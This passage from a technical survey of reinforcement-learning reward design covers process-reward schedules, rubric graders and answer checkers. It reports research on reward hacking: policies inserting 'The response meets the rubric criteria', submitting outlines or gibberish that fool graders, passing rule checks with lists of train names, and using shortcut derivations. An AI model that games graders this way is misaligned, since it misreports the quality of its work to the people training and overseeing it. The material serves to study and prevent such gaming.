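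According to the survey, preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. That is plausible, but the supplement includes no run that used the same rewards earlier. Other developers have still adopted the recipe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as examples, and describes the preference rewards as a way to "polish" the model.

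### A reward for keeping to one language

R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning, probably because its base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. To test the language-consistency reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model for about 5,000 steps with and without it. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward but declined as training continued without it.

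Accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition was about the same in both runs, but on LiveCodeBench it was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek doesn't say how large the drop was or mention repeat runs, so the drop could be noise. The team accepted the lower accuracy because people find text in a single language easier to read.

This reward stayed on for thousands of steps with no reported gaming, probably because it measures the desired property almost directly. A policy can raise it only by using one language, whereas it can raise a helpfulness score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. Time limits therefore matter most for learned graders and loose similarity measures.

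### Step scores at the start for a video-editing agent

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers. The four tasks were selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. The agent worked over multiple turns, looking at footage and running tools before it submitted a file.

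The outcome reward graded the submitted file. For selecting and ordering, a program compared the file with the released trailer. For trimming, the reward combined this kind of comparison with grades from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For sound and transitions, it used only Gemini's grades, so that task had no correctness check in the strict sense.

The process reward came from a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored each turn −1, 0 or +1 in three separate votes. If $r_{i,t}$ is the average vote for turn $t$ of rollout $i$, the advantage for that turn is

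$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage from the outcome reward, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the process scores at the same turn across the group. One version kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30:

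$$\lambda_u = 0.5\left(1-\frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3 \quad\text{for } 20<u<30.$$

The cube makes most of the reduction happen early. The weight is 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. Over the whole run, the agent received the equivalent of about 22 updates at full weight instead of 50.

| Training | Selecting | Ordering | Trimming | Sound and transitions | Rollouts cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
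| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 1.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.3 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 44.1 |
| Faded process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 6.2 |

(The 0.46 for ordering is recalculated from the overall average.)

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The trained agent made 166 tool calls per rollout, compared with 52 after outcome-only training, and 44.1% of its rollouts were cut off by a limit on turns or length. On shot selection, it scored lower than the untrained model and barely above the 0.478 it could have earned by submitting every candidate shot.

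Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent used so much of its budget on inspection and reasoning that it had too little left to finish. The scoring rules may have encouraged this. A turn that finds new, relevant information earns +1, while a routine file operation earns 0. Suppose seven of eight rollouts inspect another useful clip at turn 30, and the eighth writes its answer to a file. If the judge treats writing the file as routine, the process term gives the eighth rollout's turn −1.24 and each of the others +0.18. Training then discourages writing the answer at that point unless the rollout's outcome advantage is above 1.24.

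Fading the weight prevented most of the damage. The average on the first three tasks was 0.568, effectively tied with the 0.559 from outcome-only training. The faded version was slightly worse at selecting and trimming, and its lead comes from the 15 ordering tasks. Sound and transitions improved much more, from 0.201 to 0.293.

The sound task may have gained most because its rollouts were long and mixed good turns with bad ones, which an outcome reward alone can't distinguish. The process judge labelled 17% of the untrained model's turns on this task as good and 36% as bad, whereas good turns clearly outnumbered bad ones on the other tasks.

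Each method had one training run. Two Gemini models supplied the process scores and the final grades for sound, and they may share preferences, which would make the gain look larger than it is.

### Early for guidance, late for style

Both schedules limited how long the policy trained against a learned grader, but the limits differed widely. The video-editing agent trained on 128 rollouts per update, so its 22 updates at full weight amount to about 2,800 rollouts. In an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek used 512 rollouts per step. At that batch size, 400 steps would be about 205,000 rollouts. A designer can't reuse either step count without considering the batch size, the learning rate and the weight on the soft score.

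An early soft score makes sense when the policy needs guidance that the correctness check can't provide. On long tasks, the policy can learn useful habits from step scores before it succeeds often enough to learn from outcomes alone. Later training on the outcome can correct some of the bad habits, but not all of them. Twenty updates after the process reward had ended, the faded version still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent.

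Applying the soft score late in training suits qualities that readers want but the correctness check doesn't measure, such as tone or clarity. If the policy learns these early, later training on correctness may erode them, as happened with language consistency. However, any gaming the soft score causes stays in the finished model, because no later training stage removes it.

Robotics provides a better-controlled test of adding style late. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, first trained robots on the task alone and then added rewards for behaviour such as smooth movement. On four manipulation tasks, with a quarter of the final weight on behaviour, robots trained this way succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% for robots trained on the full reward from the start. Behaviour terms can prevent a robot from exploring enough to learn the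 task. But physical measures of movement are harder to game than a learned grader, so this result is better evidence for adding style late than for any particular way of scoring explanations.

For the pharmacology question, the score for similarity to the specimen reasoning belongs early in training if it is meant to help the model learn pharmacology. If it is meant to produce a rationale that students can follow, it fits better in a late stage, ideally applied only when the answer is correct.

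### When a fading weight has no effect

Ordinary GRPO can cancel a schedule the same way it cancels a small fixed weight. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) gives a right answer that resembles expert-guided output a bonus that falls linearly from 1 to 0 over training. If training divides the summed reward by the group's standard deviation, then in groups where every answer is right, the bonus keeps its full influence until it is practically zero.

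The video-editing agent avoids this problem because its formula applies $\lambda$ after normalising the process scores. Another option is to drop groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, as He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, do for a search agent. They multiply their soft scores by

$$a_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{(t-0.9T)/10}},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total. In a run of 1,000 steps, the multiplier is still 0.99 at step 850 and falls below 0.01 by step 950. This leaves the soft scores on for most of training, which gives a policy far more time to exploit them than the video-editing schedule does. The method beat earlier search agents by 5.8% on average, but that comparison covers the whole method and doesn't isolate the schedule.

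### Choosing the moment

Zhao and colleagues chose their window after seeing the fixed-weight run fail, and they report no other window. The failure was visible in the outcome reward but not in the process reward, which improved steadily.

An answer key is enough to decide when to introduce a soft score late in training. Freitag and colleagues switch when the task reward stops improving, provided it is more than 1.5 times what a random policy earns. On four-option questions, that would mean waiting until accuracy levels off above 37.5%. *DHRCL* (2026), a method for training models to write code, also moves between stages according to the trend in progress. Before each move, it restores the checkpoint that did best on a validation measure, which limits the harm from switching too late.

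It is harder to know when to stop. Falling accuracy on held-out questions is a clear warning, but accuracy can hold steady while explanations get worse. Another grader can help if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Some signs, such as the share of unfinished rollouts, can be measured without a grader, and a rise from 0.3% to 44.1% would be hard to miss. Reasoning length is less informative, because the faded version of the video-editing agent wrote the longest reasoning and got the best overall score.

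A team without a trusted measure of explanation quality can't identify the right moment from training curves alone. It can save checkpoints regularly and have people who know the subject compare the checkpoints' explanations without knowing which came first. Even a few dozen comparisons could reveal a large decline, and the team could then return to the last checkpoint that readers preferred.

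## When the rubric grader or the answer check is itself fooled

A gate withholds the soft score from a wrong answer only if the correctness check marks it wrong. Checking a multiple-choice answer against a key is about as reliable as a check can be. Free-form answers in mathematics and logic are harder to check, and open-ended questions have no key, so developers often have a language model grade each response against a list of criteria. Policies have learned to fool both free-form answer checks and these rubric graders.

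### Rubrics marked by a weak grader

A rubric lists what a good response to one prompt should contain, for example a statement that the pH of pure water changes with temperature. A grading model marks each criterion $k$ as met ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

This looks like a set of small correctness checks, but every mark is a language model's judgement.

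Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. For each subject, they ran training twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and kept everything else the same. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same responses against the same rubrics. On responses from the model before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

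With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's marks improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

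A high share doesn't prove gaming, because newly credited criteria include the grader's random errors, and these make up more of the total once progress slows. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, are better evidence. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached about 0.32 and stayed there. The runs differed only in the grader, so the difference in results comes from training on the weak grader's scores, though each setting had only one run.

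The strong grader may also be better than it looks in the comparison with the panel. Against marks from medical and science experts, it scored about 80 on a balanced accuracy measure (macro-F1), the same as the panel members, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. So the panel was probably wrong about some of the credits it rejected.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases the grader gave credit for meeting only part of a multi-part criterion, in 35% for something the response never stated, and in 29% for a related claim or merely the right topic. The most common single fault was crediting one half of a two-part requirement, although the grading prompt required every part to be met. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Splitting two-part criteria into separate ones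 would be an easy precaution.

### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

A policy can also get worse while satisfying the rubric without fooling the grader. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

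| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things a response should contain and 8.6% to verified accuracy or things it should avoid. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, nine for mentioning a topic and one for making no false claims. A short, accurate answer that covers five topics earns 0.6, while a long one that mentions all nine but gets several of them wrong earns 0.9. In the medical run, the share of content criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, and responses became 2.8 times as long.

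The size of the reversal depends partly on the prompt for judging without a rubric, which told the models to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with more criteria for accuracy or brevity, so the rubric's imbalance is a likely but undemonstrated cause. HealthBench can't settle the matter, because about three-quarters of its own weight rewards content.

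### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models mark every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a warning measure that needs no grader. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sampled ten responses to each of 300 questions, and calculated how probable the policy found each response with the rubric in view and without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the measure is

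$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big).$$

Suppose the responses have an average log-probability per token of −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. Then $\Delta$ is −0.3, and a typical token is 0.74 times as probable when the policy can't see the rubric. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy answers without the rubric much as it would with it. The rubric-guided responses are a good target because even the untrained model met about 75% of the medical rubric by weight when it could read the rubric, more than any trained version met without it.

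The measure followed the panel's marks closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, it peaked in mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's marks, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. But the practical benefit was modest. In the medical runs with the weak grader, at three model sizes, the checkpoint with the highest training reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below the best panel score, and the checkpoint picked by $\Delta$ scored at most 0.13% below it.

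The measure can't detect a gap in the rubric, because its target is a response written to satisfy that same rubric. With the strong grader, the measure kept improving through the last checkpoint, even as judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained model.

### Claiming to meet the rubric

Some policies learn to write that they have met the rubric instead of meeting it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed a larger model the rubric and told it to write sample answers that would maximise the score. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on these samples, then trained it by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B grading answers against the rubric. One science prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution. The trained model's response included claims that it derived the distribution and was at least 7,000 words long, as well as the sentence "The response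 meets the rubric criteria." It received full marks, while a response from a differently trained model that wrote out actual formulas received 0.648.

By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's responses. Wang and colleagues had the same grader mark the flagged responses again, with instructions to ignore mere claims and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it credited. A script then removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. The average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The script accounted for only 0.018 of this drop, and the new instructions for the rest. The grader could evidently recognise most of the empty claims once it had to quote evidence.

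In a second run, the larger model's instructions no longer mentioned maximising the score, and a different trick appeared. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, the policy wrote an outline with instructions to discuss performance and provide a quantitative example, and the grader gave it 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a rule for detecting such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

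Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy learned from the sample answers to claim compliance, and that reinforcement learning then amplified this habit. When they replaced the samples with token-by-token guidance on the policy's own responses, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of responses at step 600. Regrading barely changed that policy's score, but it covered only the flagged responses, so it couldn't have lowered the score by more than 0.017.

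They used the stricter grading only to measure the problem. A policy trained against that grading might learn to write derivations that are easy to quote but false, because a quotation shows only that the text is present, not that it is correct.

Planting a known flaw in the grader makes it easier to study how a policy finds it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training environment that adds chosen biases to the grader, so that researchers can tell when exploitation begins. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that policies in one such experiment exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps.

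Two proposed remedies change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so that the rubric varies from step to step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, so it could add a missing penalty for false claims, which dropping criteria cannot do.

### Mathematics checks that are too strict or too lenient

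Answer checks in mathematics usually compare the final answer with the answer key by fixed rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that these rules almost never accept a wrong answer but reject about 14% of right ones, such as "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours". On a harder set of problems, one rule-based check rejected 22% of right answers. The rules also rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, so the problem grows as models improve.

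The obvious fix is to have a language model recheck the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three versions of the check. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

| Check | Accuracy (%) | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | no |
| Rules, then an ordinary 1.5B model | 57.3 | no |
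| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned for checking | 55.6 | yes, from about step 450 |

The ordinary model added 2.3 points for about 26% more training time. Fine-tuning made it better at classifying a fixed set of answers, raising the share of right answers it recognized from 49% to 62%, but made it a worse reward. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's answers fell, and accuracy then collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long gibberish. The rules rejected these answers, but the fine-tuned model then accepted them.

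Huang and colleagues also tested the checking models directly with 13 kinds of fake answer. The ordinary model accepted bare symbols 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned one 29.5%, a small difference given that the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find the ordinary model's flaws, but with one run for each model, chance could also explain the result. Either way, a training run without exploitation doesn't show that a check is safe to use with a stronger policy.

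A checking model that gives its decision without writing out any reasoning was much harder to fool. The main kinds of fake answer fooled it at most about 1% of the time, and when it supplied the reward, its marks stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for such weaknesses before training by giving a check many odd inputs. This can reveal faults such as a code checker that accepts printed text as proof that a program works.

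### Right labels without the rule

A check can work as written and still test the wrong thing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which a model must find the rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, based on descriptions of the trains. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The check applies the answer to the listed trains and compares the resulting directions with the true ones. It therefore also passes "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", even though that isn't a rule.

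To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and test the answer again, which a list of names fails but a real rule still passes. GPT-5-nano's answers passed the original check but failed the second on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. The full GPT-5 gave such answers on 4 of all 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5-mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

Models not trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers never took this shortcut. This is only weak evidence that such training causes the shortcut, because Helff and colleagues only presume how the closed models were trained, and two of the three open models known to have had such training took no shortcuts either.

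Their training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one on the original check and the other on the check with renamed trains. In the first run, the scores from the two checks separated at around step 250, and by step 500 the original check gave 3.5 more points out of 10 than the renamed one. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one run of each kind, on one type of puzzle, but the flaw in the check was the only difference between the runs.

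*Right Answer, Wrong Method* looks for shortcuts in science and mathematics, where a model can reach the right number without the derivation the problem was meant to test. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size from the sixth root and tried nearby primes until the product matched. The paper's detector, a vote among language models, flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on the hardest set. Among answers credited as correct, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

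The paper calls these figures lower bounds because the detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts identified. But the detector also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered sound. If both error rates held on all problems, it would overcount shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions used them. The false-alarm rate must be lower on easy problems, where the detector flagged hardly anything, but the 8.2% figure could still be too high.

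A prompt that forbade shortcuts and let the model give up cut the flagged share from 22.3% to 6.9%. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were correct and reached by sound reasoning fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Much of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts.

The audit includes no training experiment, so it can't show whether rewarding only the final answer teaches models to take shortcuts. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini Pro took fewer shortcuts, which suggests that more training doesn't necessarily make shortcuts more common.

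### What a faulty check does to a gate

A check can pass a wrong answer or miss a right one. Gupta and Joshi write $\rho^+$ for the share of wrong answers that pass and $\rho^-$ for the share of right answers that fail. With a reward of 1 for passing, a right answer then earns more on average than a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If the errors are random, a smaller $J$ mostly slows learning. In one surveyed experiment, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although another model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

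Errors that a policy can trigger at will are far more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a check that passed any response containing "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound check. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

When a gate makes the soft scores depend on the correctness check, both kinds of error in the check also affect the soft scores. In the running example, correctness has a weight of 0.4 and each soft score has a weight of 0.3. Suppose the check accepts one wrong answer and rejects one right answer.

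| Answer | Both soft scores | Faulty check | Advantage, gate with sound check | Advantage, gate with faulty check | Advantage, plain sum with faulty check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.8 | fails | +1.42 | −0.93 | −0.18 |
| wrong | 0.9 | passes | −0.94 | +1.46 | +1.51 |
| right | 0.2 | passes | +0.46 | +0.39 | −0.04 |
| wrong | 0.3 | fails | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1.29 |

The wrong answer now gets 0.94, the highest reward in the group, so training reinforces both the answer and its explanation. The best answer gets zero, whereas a plain sum would have given it 0.48 for its explanation. Failing to recognize a correct answer therefore does more harm when the reward is gated on correctness.

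The gate also increases how much reward a wrong answer gains by fooling the check. In a plain sum, a false pass adds the correctness weight of 0.4. With a gate, it adds the soft scores too, so the eloquent wrong answer gains 0.94. Narrow ranges like HERO's don't help, because a false pass moves a wrong answer into the upper range.

Rejecting correct answers does harm even on questions that the policy has mastered. If all eight answers in a group are right and the check rejects one, that one gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. If the check missed 14% of correct answers independently, it would reject at least one in about 70% of such groups. Misses tend to cluster on the same questions, so the true figure is probably lower. Training then discourages an unusual way of writing the answer, along with the explanation that came with it. Having a second model reconsider rejected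 answers reduces this harm, but it also gives the policy a new way to pass with a wrong answer.

Testing the check once before training is not enough, because the policy's outputs change as it trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a checking model that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. They recommend measuring how often the check accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, using the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. If soft scores count only for responses that pass the check, the responses most worth reading are those that passed with the highest soft scores, since a successful exploit will be among them.

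If an exploit is found late, the policy may have learned a habit that is hard to remove. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed check with a trusted one at regular intervals during training. Using the trusted check every tenth step was enough where the flaw had only stalled progress, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.
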